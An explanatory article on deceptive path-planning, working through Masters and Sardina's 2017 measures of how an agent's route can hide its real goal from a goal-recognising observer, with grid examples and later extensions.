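# Deceptive Path-Planning: Masters and Sardina's Account of Agents That Hide Their Goals

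## How an observer infers where an agent is going

Deceptive path-planning is the problem of finding a route that keeps observers unsure, for as long as possible, where the traveller is going. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina formally defined the problem and proposed a measure of how deceptive a path is, along with four strategies for planning one. Both worked at RMIT University in Melbourne, and the paper appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Deceptive routes had appeared in earlier work on drones and robots, but as far as Masters and Sardina knew, nobody had treated one as the solution to a path-planning problem.

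Masters and Sardina give the example of a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An assassin's controller watches the convoy and will send the assassin as soon as the destination is clear. The problem is to find the path that makes the controller least likely to pick the right destination.

A detour that fools one observer may reveal the agent's intentions to another, so judging whether a path is deceptive requires a model of the observer. Masters and Sardina took theirs from goal recognition, the branch of AI that infers an agent's goal from its observed behaviour. If a method can rank destinations by how likely they look to an observer, a planner can use the same ranking to find places where the true destination looks unlikely. Sardina, in *Goal-Intention Recognition*, a page about this line of research, calls deceptive behaviour the "dual problem" of recognition.

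### Nodes, edges and costs

A path-planning domain consists of a set of nodes (locations), a set of edges that join some nodes to others, and a cost for crossing each edge. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its edges. The optimal cost between two nodes x and y, written optc(x, y), is the lowest cost of any path from x to y. Standard search algorithms compute it quickly. In the 2017 paper, cost and distance are the same thing.

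The running example is a small grid of eleven columns and eleven rows, with nodes from (0,0) at the bottom left to (10,10) at the top right. The agent starts at (5,0), in the middle of the bottom edge, and moves one node up, down, left or right at a cost of 1 per move. Its real goal is the top right corner, (10,10), and the one false goal is the top left corner, (0,10). The grid has no obstacles, so the optimal cost between two nodes is the number of columns plus the number of rows between them. The optimal cost from the start to either goal is therefore 15, for five moves sideways and ten up. These moves can come in any order, which gives 3,003 optimal routes to each corner.

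An observer who sees part of a journey on this grid wants a probability for each corner. Traditionally, observers kept a library of known plans and looked for the plan that best matched the observations. This works badly for movement because somebody has to write the library, and a traveller can cross a city in more ways than anyone could list.

### Judging a goal by the cost of reaching it

In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planning program that generates the relevant plans on demand. Their method assumes that an agent pursuing a goal is more likely to follow an efficient plan than a wasteful one. An earlier version, from 2009, kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it fitted everything the observer had seen, so one wasted step could rule out the true goal. The 2010 version allows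 for wasted steps but treats a goal as less probable if the agent would have wasted steps in pursuing it.

For each candidate goal, the observer takes the lowest cost of any plan that includes all the observed behaviour and subtracts the lowest cost of any plan that leaves out at least some of it. The lower this cost difference, the better the goal explains what the observer saw. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to turn the differences into probabilities, multiplying the likelihood of the observations under each goal by the goal's prior probability (how probable it seemed beforehand) and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

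Suppose the observer sees the agent at (6,0), one step to the right of the start. The shortest route to the real goal has length 15 whether or not it passes through (6,0), because the agent could have gone up first, so the difference is 0. The shortest route to the false goal has length 17 if it passes through (6,0) and 15 if it avoids it, a difference of 2. The observer therefore judges the real goal more likely, because its difference is smaller.

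Ramírez and Geffner illustrated the method with a less direct walk, also on an 11 by 11 grid but with diagonal moves at a cost of √2 and six possible goals, A to F. The agent wanders before ending at E. Its path matches no lowest-cost plan for any of the six goals, so the 2009 method would have ruled them all out. The 2010 method gives the highest probabilities to A, B and C for the first three steps, to C and D after step seven, and to E alone after step eleven. At step six the cost difference is about 3.2 for A and 0.8 for C, so C is by then rated more likely than A.

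The method contains an approximation that matters on grids. In principle, the observer should add up the probabilities of all the plans that lead to a goal, but Ramírez and Geffner use only the single lowest-cost plan. The number of lowest-cost routes to a goal, such as the 3,003 that lead to a corner, therefore doesn't affect what their observer infers.

### Why the start and the current node are enough

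The two-cost comparison is slow, particularly finding the lowest-cost route that avoids something, which ordinary path-planners cannot do without modification. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), a companion paper, Masters and Sardina reduce the computation in two stages.

Masters and Sardina began by replacing the lowest-cost route that avoids the observations with the lowest-cost route overall. The two nearly always cost the same. If the agent has already wasted a step, the lowest-cost route does not include all its observed moves. If it has wasted nothing, another route usually has the same cost. The costs differ only when every lowest-cost route to a goal runs through the observed nodes.

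The second stage removes the observations themselves. The cheapest route that passes through everything the observer has seen splits into two pieces: the travel up to the current node n, and the cheapest way on from n to the goal. The first piece costs the same whichever goal the agent has in mind. When the observer compares two goals, it appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is

cost difference = optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

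where s is the start, n the current node and g the goal under consideration. In words, it is how far the agent is from the goal now, less how far it was when it set out. The value is zero for every goal at the start, falls by 1 with each unit of progress towards a goal and rises by 1 with each unit of retreat.

A detour shows how the cost of travel so far cancels out. If the agent steps left to (4,0) and then right to (6,0), it reaches (6,0) at a cost of 3 instead of 1. With that travel included, the cost differences are 2 for the real goal and 4 for the false one, compared with 0 and 2 for the direct step. The short formula, which leaves out the travel, gives −1 and 1. In all three cases the false goal's cost difference is 2 higher, and the ranking depends only on that gap.

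The formula makes a goal more probable when the agent has made progress toward it, even if another goal is closer. If there is a third goal at (5,2), two moves above the start, an agent at (6,0) is 3 moves from it and 14 from the real goal at (10,10). The real goal is still more probable, because the agent has moved one step nearer to it and one step further from the third goal.

The simplification can change the ranking in one situation, which Ramírez and Geffner had raised in advance as a reason to keep the longer formula. Suppose three goals lie above the start, one to the left, one straight ahead and one to the right, and the agent walks straight up. So far it is on an optimal route to all three. But the middle goal has only one optimal route, so Ramírez and Geffner held that this goal predicts the behaviour better and deserves a higher probability. When Masters and Sardina built this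 case, the original formula gave the middle goal 0.342 and the others 0.329 each, while theirs gave all three 0.333. They answered that the original formula soon stops matching this intuition, since it also rates two goals as equal when one has two optimal routes and the other has 3,003. The reply is a good one, and the case is rare. It never came up in the 990 test problems they generated from video-game maps and room layouts. On the room layouts, the original formula took four to twelve times as long as the version with only the first change.

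Since the cost difference depends only on the start and the current node, an observer who knows where agents enter can work out the probabilities for every node before any agent arrives. Masters and Sardina call the result a heat-map. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019), a longer version of the work, gives the example of an airport. Security staff need not follow a passenger to the newsagent, the toilets and the coffee stand, because they can rank the boarding gates just as well from one sighting and the entrance the passenger used. This holds because the agent's location captures everything relevant about its state, the start is fixed, and an agent must cover the stretches of a path in order. Masters and Sardina acknowledge the drawback that a passenger who has walked straight towards a gate gets the same ranking as one who has zigzagged between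 all the others, if they are standing on the same spot. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, call this counter-intuitive, since a human watcher would surely take the recent history into account.

### The probabilities on the grid

Cost differences rank the goals, but the observer needs a rule to convert them into probabilities. In the figures here, the probability of a goal is proportional to exp(−0.1 × cost difference), with equal priors for both goals. At (6,0) the cost difference is −1 for the real goal and 1 for the false one, so their scores are exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105 and exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905. Dividing the real goal's score by the sum of the two gives it a probability of 0.55.

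Anywhere on the column x = 5, the agent is equally far from both corners, so the cost differences match and each goal gets a probability of 0.50. A step up brings the agent one unit nearer to both goals, so it doesn't change either probability. The probabilities therefore depend only on the agent's column, and the heat-map of this grid consists of vertical stripes.

| Column x | Cost difference of real goal minus that of false goal | Probability of real goal (multiplier 0.1) | Probability of real goal (multiplier 1) |
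|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.27 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 8 | −6 | 0.65 | 0.998 |
| 10 | −10 | 0.73 | above 0.999 |

The multiplier sets how strongly the observer expects agents to choose low-cost paths. As the last column shows, raising it concentrates the probability on the most likely goal, but that goal is the same in every row.

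Masters and Sardina introduced the exponential form in 2019, in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*. Of the 2017 papers, *Deceptive Path-Planning* requires only that a lower cost difference mean a higher probability, and its companion used Ramírez and Geffner's rule, an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the cost difference. The 2019 paper replaced the sigmoid because it can raise the leading goal's probability when an agent merely walks in circles. In one of the paper's examples, that probability was 0.42 when the agent first reached a certain cell and 0.48 on its tenth visit, although the agent had only looped in between. With the exponential, extra path cost that counts equally against every goal multiplies every score by the same factor, which cancels when the scores are rescaled. Masters and colleagues kept the exponential in 2021. On the grid, the choice of rule changes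 the probabilities but not which goal is ahead at any node. Given the same cost differences and the same multiplier of 0.1, the sigmoid gives the real goal a probability of 0.52 at (6,0) and 0.51 at (6,10), while the exponential gives it 0.55 at both.

### The problem, stated formally

With an observer in place, Masters and Sardina define a deceptive path-planning problem as a combination of three things:

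- a path-planning problem, meaning a domain, a start and a real goal;
- a set of candidate goals, which includes the real one;
- a model of the observer, meaning a rule that gives each candidate a probability after any sequence of observations.

For the convoy, the candidates are the five destinations and the model describes the assassin's controller. On the grid, there are two candidates and the model is the exponential rule. A solution is a path from the start to the real goal that deceives this observer, either by making a false goal look more likely or by keeping the real one from standing out. The definition allows any model that produces probabilities. Masters and Sardina adopt Ramírez and Geffner's observer only later in the paper, when they need to calculate how close to its goal an agent can get before the deception must end.

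Masters and Sardina make two simplifying assumptions about the observer. The first is that it is naive, meaning it does not expect deception. When the agent steps left to (4,0), the observer lowers the probability of the real goal to 0.45 without considering that the step may be meant to mislead it. The second is that the observer expects agents to be rational, in the narrow sense that they keep their costs down. The method needs this assumption because a difference in cost is evidence about an agent's goal only if agents try to keep costs down.

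Masters and Sardina defend both assumptions as reasonable for a single or first encounter, but concede that an observer who met the same agent repeatedly might adapt. This defence better justifies assuming that the observer doesn't learn than assuming that it isn't suspicious. A controller planning an assassination has good reason to expect a decoy route even the first time. In later work, the observer in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) still expects a roughly optimal path to each goal, while *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies an observer that learns.

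## What makes a step or a path deceptive, and by how much

Once the observer's rule is set, every node on a map has a probability for each candidate goal. Masters and Sardina use these probabilities to measure deception in three ways. Magnitude is how wrong or unsure the observer is at a single node. Density is higher when fewer nodes on a path reveal the real goal. Extent is how much of the journey the agent completes before the deception permanently ends.

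### Truthful and deceptive steps

In this account, a step is a node on the path, not a move between nodes. A step is truthful if the real goal is strictly more probable there than every other candidate goal, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. In the running example, the agent starts at (5,0) on a grid, with its real goal at (10,10) and a false goal at (0,10). Every node on or to the left of the column x = 5 is deceptive, and the rest are truthful.

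Masters and Sardina distinguish two kinds of deception: simulation, which shows what is false, and dissimulation, which hides what is real. They follow J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, writers on military strategy who defined deception as the distortion of perceived reality and held that these are the only two ways to achieve it. Bell and Whaley published their book *Cheating* (1982) under the pseudonym J. Barton Bowyer, which is why the 2017 paper cites Bell, Whaley and Bowyer as if they were three people.

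An agent simulates at a node where some false goal is more probable than the real one, and dissimulates where some false goal is at least as probable. It therefore dissimulates whenever it simulates, and the deceptive steps are exactly those at which it dissimulates. The agent does both to the left of column 5 and only dissimulates on the column itself.

A step is deceptive if even one false goal is more probable than the real goal. For example, if the real goal has a probability of 0.3 and two false goals have 0.5 and 0.2, the step is deceptive even though the real goal is more probable than one of the false ones. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) restates the condition with a formula that uses "for all" false goals, which would make this step truthful. The wording beside the formula is still "some other goal", so the formula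 is probably a slip. The two versions agree when there is only one false goal, as on the grid.

### Magnitude: how wrong, or how unsure

Each kind of deception has its own measure. For simulation it is the lead of the strongest false goal over the real one:

simulation(n) = max P(g | n) − P(real | n), with the maximum taken over the false goals g

At the false goal's corner, (0,10), the exponential rule with a multiplier of 0.1 gives the false goal a probability of 0.73 and the real goal 0.27. The simulation is therefore about 0.46, the highest value on the grid. It is 0 on column 5 and negative to the right of it.

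For dissimulation, Masters and Sardina use Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in a set of probabilities:

dissimulation(n) = −Σ P(g | n) × log₂ P(g | n), with the sum taken over all the candidate goals

Two tied goals give 1 bit, the maximum for two goals. For the convoy's five possible destinations, the maximum is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

The 2017 paper prints this formula without the minus sign. As printed, a tie scores −1 and complete certainty scores 0, so a higher value would mean less ambiguity. The paper names Shannon's entropy, so the intended formula is clear. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning*, repeated the formula without the sign and set out to maximise it, which taken literally would send the agent wherever the observer is surest of its goal. Their software presumably used the correct sign, because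 the dissimulating path in their case study circles near the start, where the goals are still hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues restored the minus sign but wrote that the agent picks the action with the lowest value, although their text describes it as maximising entropy.

Even with the right sign, entropy measures how unsure the observer is, not whether it is mistaken. Entropy is 0.84 bits both at (0,10), where the observer favours the wrong corner, and at (10,10), where it favours the correct corner by the same margin. Entropy also doesn't drop much where a step turns truthful. It is still 0.99 bits at (6,0), one move to the right of the start.

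The size of either measure also depends on how the observer turns cost differences into probabilities. If the multiplier is 1 instead of 0.1, the simulation at (0,10) rises from 0.46 to above 0.999. If the observer applies the older sigmoid rule to the same cost differences, with a multiplier of 0.1, it falls to about 0.14. Masters and Sardina found in their 2019 tests that the sigmoid flattened the probabilities in this way, so they added 800 to every cost difference before applying it. On this grid, that brings the simulation back to 0.46. Density and extent are the same under all these rules as long as the priors are equal, because they depend only on which goal is most probable at each node, and the choice of rule doesn't change that.

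Masters and Sardina left the magnitude of deception for future work. Liu and colleagues, who trained agents to conceal which reward they were pursuing, later measured it by averaging the simulation value over whole paths. Their honest agent averaged −0.24 and their deceptive ones between −0.16 and −0.009. All these averages are negative, so even with the most deceptive agent, the real goal was on average slightly more probable than its strongest rival.

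Xu and colleagues planned paths by adding up the magnitude of deception along the way, measured as simulation, dissimulation or a weighted sum of the two. Simulation can never exceed 1, but the maximum for dissimulation, which is measured by entropy, rises with the number of goals. Equal weights therefore give dissimulation more influence as goals are added. Consistent with this, the equal-weight version performed like simulation with up to three goals and like dissimulation with more.

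### Density: how often the path gives the goal away

At the start of any path, every cost difference is zero, so with equal priors all the goals tie and the first node is deceptive. The last node is truthful because Masters and Sardina assume the observer sees the agent stay at its goal. The first truthful point and the last deceptive point (LDP) lie somewhere in between, and every node after the LDP is truthful.

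A path is strongly deceptive if every node up to the last deceptive point (LDP) is deceptive. It is weakly deceptive if the agent passes through truthful nodes before the LDP. "Strongly" means only "without interruption", so a path can be strongly deceptive even if it is deceptive only at the start, as when an agent walks right from (5,0) and then up to its goal.

Density counts the moments at which the observer could identify the real goal:

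density = 1 / (number of truthful steps)

A path with fewer truthful steps has a higher density. Despite the name, the formula does not divide by the length of the path, so a path with ten truthful steps out of eleven has the same density as one with ten out of a thousand. Density also depends on how fine the grid is, because halving the width of its squares doubles the number of truthful steps on the same route and so halves the density.

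### Extent: deceiving further, not longer

An agent that wants to hide its goal for as long as possible should make the LDP as late as it can. But "late" is hard to define for paths of different lengths. Masters and Sardina compare a path whose LDP comes at step 312, with 200 steps still to go, and another whose LDP comes at step 203, with only 10 to go. The first path has the later LDP if we count steps from the start, but the agent on the second path is much closer to its goal when the deception stops.

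Loops make the problem worse. On the grid, the agent could step left to (4,0) and back fifty times before heading right. Its LDP would then come after 100 moves, with the agent still at the start. Masters and Sardina call this deceiving longer rather than deceiving further. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas had run into the same problem when they measured how many steps an agent can take in a given layout without revealing its goal. Once they allowed wasteful paths, the count had no upper limit, so they gave the agent a budget.

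Masters and Sardina avoid the need for a budget by ignoring the distance travelled and measuring how much of the necessary work the agent has done:

path completion at n = optc(s, g) − optc(n, g)

Masters and Sardina liken path completion to task completion in a project plan, which depends on how much work is left rather than how much effort has gone in. The extent of a path's deception is its completion at the last deceptive point (LDP), with the real goal as g.

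Path completion is the observer's cost difference with the sign reversed, though Masters and Sardina do not point this out in their 2017 paper. A node is therefore deceptive exactly when the agent has made at least as much progress towards some false goal as towards the real one. To deceive further, the agent needs moves that make progress towards both goals.

On the grid, moves up do this and moves to the right do not, so the order of the moves matters a great deal:

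| Path from (5,0) to (10,10) | Cost | LDP | Completion at LDP | Truthful steps | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10, then right 5 | 15 | (5,10) | 10 of 15 | 5 | 1/5 |
| Right 5, then up 10 | 15 | (5,0) | 0 of 15 | 15 | 1/15 |
| Right 1, left 1, up 10, right 5 | 17 | (5,10) | 10 of 15 | 6 | 1/6 |

The top two paths are both optimal, but one hides the goal for two-thirds of the journey while the other reveals it with the first move. A path can therefore deceive and still be optimal. The third path is weakly deceptive because it has the same extent as the first but reveals the goal once, at (6,0), before the agent steps back.

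These scores depend on which goals the observer has in mind. Suppose there is a second false goal at (10,8), two squares below the real one. Walking right and then up now keeps the agent on an optimal route to both (10,8) and (10,10), so those two goals tie until the agent reaches (10,8). That path's completion at the LDP rises from 0 to 13. The path that goes up first stays at 10 and is now the less deceptive of the two by this measure. Extent ignores how far apart the goals are, so it seems to overrate the right-hand route, since an observer who had narrowed the destination down to two nearby squares would know most of what it wanted to know.

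Xu and colleagues had a related complaint, that the LDP depends only on the real goal and one false goal. Their alternative rewards the magnitude of deception on each stretch of the path, multiplied by the length of that stretch, so it needs a limit on the total distance. When they raised the limit, their planner produced loops, which prolong the deception in a way that path completion was meant to exclude.

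### How close the agent can get

No path on the original grid can beat a completion of 10, because every goal has a radius of maximum probability (RMP). The goal is strictly the most probable at every node closer than this distance, but there is at least one node at exactly this distance where it is not.

The LDP is a deceptive node, so it cannot lie inside the real goal's radius. The agent can, however, go to a deceptive node on the edge of the radius and then take an optimal path to the goal. Every node after that is closer and therefore truthful. If a is the optimal cost from the start to the real goal, then

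maximum completion at the LDP = a − RMP

This limit holds for an observer that considers only the start and the current node. An observer that also remembers its earlier beliefs can stay deceived inside the radius.

One could find the radius by searching outwards from the real goal until a deceptive node turns up. Masters and Sardina give a shortcut that needs only three costs: a, as above; b, the optimal cost from the start to the false goal; and c, the optimal cost between the two goals. They look for a tipping point, where the goals are equally probable, on an optimal path from the real goal to the false one. If it is β from the real goal, it is c − β from the false goal. Setting the two cost differences equal gives

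β − a = (c − β) − b

β = (c + a − b) / 2

On the grid, a and b are 15 and c is 10, so β is 5. The tipping point is (5,10), which is also the upward path's LDP. If instead a = 10, b = 8 and c = 6, then β is 4. At that tipping point, the agent is 6 units closer to the real goal than when it started (10 − 4) and 6 units closer to the false one (8 − 2).

Subtracting β from a gives a maximum completion of (a + b − c) / 2, which stays the same if a and b are swapped. With two goals, then, the agent can make the same progress before the deception ends whichever goal is real, but the distance left to travel afterwards differs. In an example from Masters and Sardina's 2019 article, the goals are 8 and 11 units from the start and 9 from each other. The radius is 3 for the nearer goal and 6 for the farther one, and in both cases the agent can complete 5 units before the deception ends.

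The derivation looks only at one path between the goals, so it leaves open whether a deceptive node somewhere else might be closer. The triangle inequality, the rule that a route through a third place is never shorter than the optimal one, settles this. Let n be any deceptive node. Some false goal is at least as probable there as the real one, so its cost difference is no higher:

optc(n, false) − b ≤ optc(n, real) − a

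Travelling from the real goal to the false one by way of n costs at least c:

c ≤ optc(real, n) + optc(n, false)

If travel costs the same in both directions, optc(real, n) equals optc(n, real). Combining the two lines then gives c ≤ 2 × optc(n, real) + b − a, so n is at least (c + a − b) / 2 from the real goal. With several false goals, the bound is the smallest β, so adding a false goal can only shrink the bound or leave it unchanged.

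The condition about direction matters because the 2017 paper's definition of edges allows one-way streets. Suppose a junction is 5 from the start and 1 from each of two goals, but one-way streets make the trip back from either goal to the junction 9 long. Then a and b are 6, c is 10, and β is 5. Yet the goals tie at the junction, which is 1 away from the real goal, so β is no longer a lower bound.

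Even with two-way travel, β may be smaller than the true radius, because there may be no node at the tipping point. This never happens on the running grid, since c + a − b is always even and some node lies exactly β away. It can happen with diagonal moves, as in one of Masters and Sardina's later examples, where β is 3.53 but the cells along the path are 3.41 and 4.82 from the goal.

For such cases, Masters and Sardina say to retreat along the path to the nearest actual node, which works well on a fine grid but can go wrong on a sparse network. Suppose the real goal is 10 from the start. One false goal is 12 from the start and joined to the real goal by a road of length 8 with no junctions. A second false goal is 10 from the start and 8 from the real goal, with a junction halfway between the two goals that is 6 from the start. The formula gives 3 for the first false goal and 4 for the second,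 so it selects the first. But the only node to retreat to on that road is the false goal itself, which is 8 from the real goal and so gives a completion of 10 − 8 = 2, whereas the junction on the way to the second false goal would have given 10 − 4 = 6.

Unequal priors also move the tipping point. If the observer gives the real goal a prior probability of 0.6 on the original grid, the tipping point moves from 5 units away to about 7 with a multiplier of 0.1, but only to 5.2 with a multiplier of 1. The conversion rule therefore affects extent when the priors are unequal, though it has no effect when they are equal.

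The formula printed in 2017 takes its minimum over all candidate goals, including the real one. Comparing the real goal with itself makes c zero and b equal to a, so β is 0. Since β is never negative, the minimum would always be 0. The 2019 version excludes the real goal.

In the remaining special cases, the start and the goals line up. If the start lies on an optimal path between the goals, c equals a + b and β equals a. The agent can wander, but it cannot get any closer to its real goal without revealing that goal. If the false goal lies on an optimal path to the real one, a equals b + c and β equals c, so the agent can stay hidden only as far as the false goal. With the real goal at (10,10) and the only false goal at (5,4), the maximum completion is 4 out of 15.

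Swapping those two goals reverses the result, because the real goal is now on the way to the false one. Then b equals a + c, and β is 0. An agent walking straight to (5,4) is also on an optimal route to (10,10), so the two goals are still tied when it arrives, and the observer can tell which is real only by seeing the agent stop.

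## Four planning strategies and the observers they deceive

All four planning strategies in the 2017 paper lead the agent through a single place, which Masters and Sardina call the target node. This deceptive node is on an optimal path between the real goal and a false one, at the edge of the real goal's radius of maximum probability (RMP). That makes it the ideal place for the last deceptive point (LDP). On the 11 by 11 grid, the target node is (5,10).

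The strategies differ in how the agent reaches the target node:

- The decoy route follows an optimal path to the false goal and then one from there to the real goal, passing the target node on the way.
- The direct route follows an optimal path to the target node and then one to the real goal.
- The weighted route has the same two stages, but the search for the first stage penalises nodes that seem closer to the real goal than to the false one.
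- The pruned route is the cheapest path to the target node once the planner has removed every truthful node from the search, followed by an optimal path to the real goal.

On the open grid, the direct, weighted and pruned routes all follow the same path, straight up and then right. They differ once a wall blocks (3,5), (4,5) and (5,5). Every other node keeps its old distance to both corners, so the nodes to the right of column 5 are still the truthful ones. The shorter way round the wall is on the right, through truthful nodes, and the longer way is on the left.

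| Route | Total cost | Truthful steps before the LDP |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 25 | 0 |
| Direct | 17 | at least 3 |
| Weighted, small penalty | 17 | 3 |
| Weighted, large penalty | 21 | 0 |
| Pruned | 21 | 0 |

The search program applies the penalty by multiplying its estimate of the remaining distance by a constant α at nodes that seem closer to the real goal. Masters and Sardina require only that α be greater than 1. In this example, if the program estimates distance by counting columns and rows, the agent goes left only when α is above 11/7, or about 1.57.

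The penalty also has a flaw that a larger α would not fix. It depends on the agent's distances to the goals, whereas the observer compares progress towards them. Suppose the real goal is 10 units from the start and the false goal is 8. At a node 7 units from the real goal and 6 from the false one, the agent has moved 3 units closer to the real goal and 2 closer to the false one, so the step is truthful. The search applies no penalty there, because the false goal is closer.

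### Why the decoy route stays deceptive

Masters and Sardina state without proof that the decoy route has no truthful step before its LDP. The claim follows from the triangle inequality. As before, let a be the optimal cost from the start to the real goal, b the optimal cost from the start to the false goal, and c the optimal cost between the two goals.

After the agent has travelled a distance d along an optimal path to the false goal, that goal's cost difference is −d. The real goal's cost difference cannot be lower, because travelling d brings the agent at most d closer to any goal. The false goal is therefore at least as probable as the real one along the whole path.

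The agent then turns towards the real goal. After a further distance e, the cost difference is e − b for the false goal and (c − e) − a for the real one, assuming that travel costs the same in both directions. The step is deceptive as long as

e − b ≤ (c − e) − a

which rearranges to

c − e ≥ (c + a − b) / 2

The left side is the remaining distance to the real goal, and the right side is β, the distance from the real goal to the tipping point. The agent therefore stays deceptive until it reaches the target node.

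The pruned search always finds a path, because the decoy route reaches the target node through deceptive nodes alone and so survives the pruning. For the same reason, the pruned route is never longer than the decoy route. Masters and Sardina describe the pruned route as the shortest of all fully deceptive paths. Strictly, it is the shortest of those that pass through the chosen target node, since another deceptive node at the same distance from the real goal might be easier to reach.

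### The 2017 experiment

Masters and Sardina tested the strategies on 50 problems from two video-game maps, adding three randomly placed candidate goals to each. For each problem, they generated the shortest path and one path per strategy. They cut each path off at the RMP, because every path is truthful beyond it, and ran Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser at six points along the remaining section.

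| Route | Mean cost | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| Decoy | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Direct | 245.2 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Weighted | 245.6 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Pruned | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The six columns on the right give the percentage of paths that were deceptive at each point. The direct route's percentage rises from 62 to 74 at the end because some paths became truthful and then deceptive again.

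The weighting did not clearly help. The weighted route did better than the direct one at two of the six points and worse at the other four, never by more than three paths out of 50.

The pruned search took about 700 times as long as the direct and weighted searches because the program calculated probabilities during the search instead of reading them from a precomputed heat-map.

The two rows of 100s show that the program works, but not that its paths would deceive a different observer. The pruned search removes the nodes that its model of the observer rates as truthful, and the recogniser in the test ranks goals the same way as that model except in one rare case. The path lengths are more informative. On average, the paths that completely deceived this observer were 15% longer than the shortest path, while the decoy route was 74% longer.

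Masters and Sardina expected people to react differently from the automated observer. A person who sees the agent reach the false goal and keep going knows at once that it was not the destination, but the automated observer stays deceived until the agent reaches the target node.

### An observer that loses confidence

When an agent walks in circles, a more suspicious observer might notice that its behaviour makes little sense for any goal, but Ramírez and Geffner's sigmoid rule produces more confident predictions. In their 2019 paper on irrational agents, Masters and Sardina proved that this happens whenever wasted effort adds the same extra cost for every goal. On a zigzagging path, with a multiplier of 1, the rule gave one goal a probability of 0.98 and a few steps later gave a different goal 0.995. A rival formula by Mor Vered and colleagues also failed, giving the highest probability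 to whichever goal was farthest from the start as the waste grew.

Their remedy begins with a rationality measure:

rationality measure = max [optc(s, g) / optc(s, observations, g)], with the maximum taken over all candidate goals g

The denominator is the cost of the lowest-cost path to g that includes everything the observer has seen. The measure is 1 if the behaviour so far is optimal for at least one goal, and it falls as the behaviour becomes wasteful for every goal. The observer raises the measure to a power γ and uses the result as the multiplier in the exponential rule, so its probabilities even out as the behaviour becomes more erratic. When an agent looped back to the same cell with γ set to 2, the probability of its apparent goal fell from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, which is close to the one-in-three chance of guessing among the three candidate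 goals.

This observer is less confident but no harder to deceive in the 2017 sense. Masters and Sardina proved that their formula never changes the ranking of the goals, so every path keeps the same last deceptive point (LDP).

An observer could treat a low rationality measure as a warning and watch the agent more closely, but some deceptive paths would not trigger it. On the open grid, an agent that goes up and then right is always on an optimal path to its real goal, so the measure stays at 1. On the longer decoy route, the measure stays at 1 until the agent reaches the false goal, then drops to 0.6 by the time it reaches (5,10).

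### Beliefs that persist

The observers so far form a fresh opinion at every node. In extended goal recognition, which models how people misjudge goals, Masters and colleagues had the observer carry its opinion forward instead. The probabilities after one observation become the priors for the next:

new probability ∝ exp(−multiplier × cost difference) × previous probability

The multiplier now represents confidence. It is 1 when the latest move lies on an optimal path to the goal the observer already favoured, and smaller when the move departs from that path. Moves the observer expected therefore have more influence than moves it did not expect.

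In their example, an agent zigzags between two false goals before arriving at its real goal. On arrival, the ordinary model gives the real goal a probability of 0.489 and the first false goal 0.291. The extended model gives the real goal 0.045 and the first false goal 0.955, so an observer using it still believes in the wrong goal even though the agent has reached its destination, well inside the RMP.

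Memory also changes which strategy works best. Suppose that on the open grid, with the multiplier still at 0.1, the agent follows a decoy route by going up 10, left 5 to the false goal and right 10 to the real one. An observer that updates in this way after every move finally gives the false goal a probability of 0.88, while one without memory gives the real goal 0.73. If the agent instead goes up 10 and then right 5, the observer with memory gives the real goal 0.95. The decoy route, which only made the path longer in the 2017 experiment, therefore deceives an observer with memory for longer.

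The false belief in this grid example comes from counting evidence more than once. Each update uses the cost difference for the whole journey so far, although the previous probability already reflects the earlier moves. If each update used only what the latest move added, the observer would finish by giving the real goal a probability of 0.73, just like the observer without memory. Repeated counting would be a serious fault in a recogniser meant to find the true goal. Masters and colleagues want to predict what people will believe, and they describe this kind of updating as possibly mistaken but predictable. Experiments would have to test whether people make this particular mistake.

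Their model also covers attention and forgetting. When several things happen at once, the observer remembers only one, chosen by how striking it is and how well it fits a plausible route. Older observations fade and eventually disappear. An observer that has forgotten the start measures progress from the wrong place, so it can infer the wrong goal even if it calculates correctly.

Stage magic suggests that suspicion alone offers limited protection against deception. Masters and colleagues note in *Extended Goal Recognition: Lessons from Magic* (2021) that AI research often assumes a naive observer, while magicians reliably deceive audiences who expect to be fooled.

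### Repeated encounters

An observer may also learn from its mistakes. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues tested this with a neural network as the observer. They first trained it on shortest paths to recognise honest agents' goals. In each episode, the network received roughly the first half of the agent's path and gave a probability for each of five goals. It was then updated using the full path and the true goal, while the agent received the network's prediction. Each run lasted 400 episodes, on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100, and the team repeated the experiment 100 times.

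Planners with a fixed approach eventually stopped deceiving the network. One from Liu and colleagues, which keeps its goal ambiguous, did well at first because the network had seen few deceptive paths. But its route hardly changed, so the network learned to recognise it. The comparison did not include the 2017 strategies, but they would probably fail in the same way, since each returns much the same path for the same problem.

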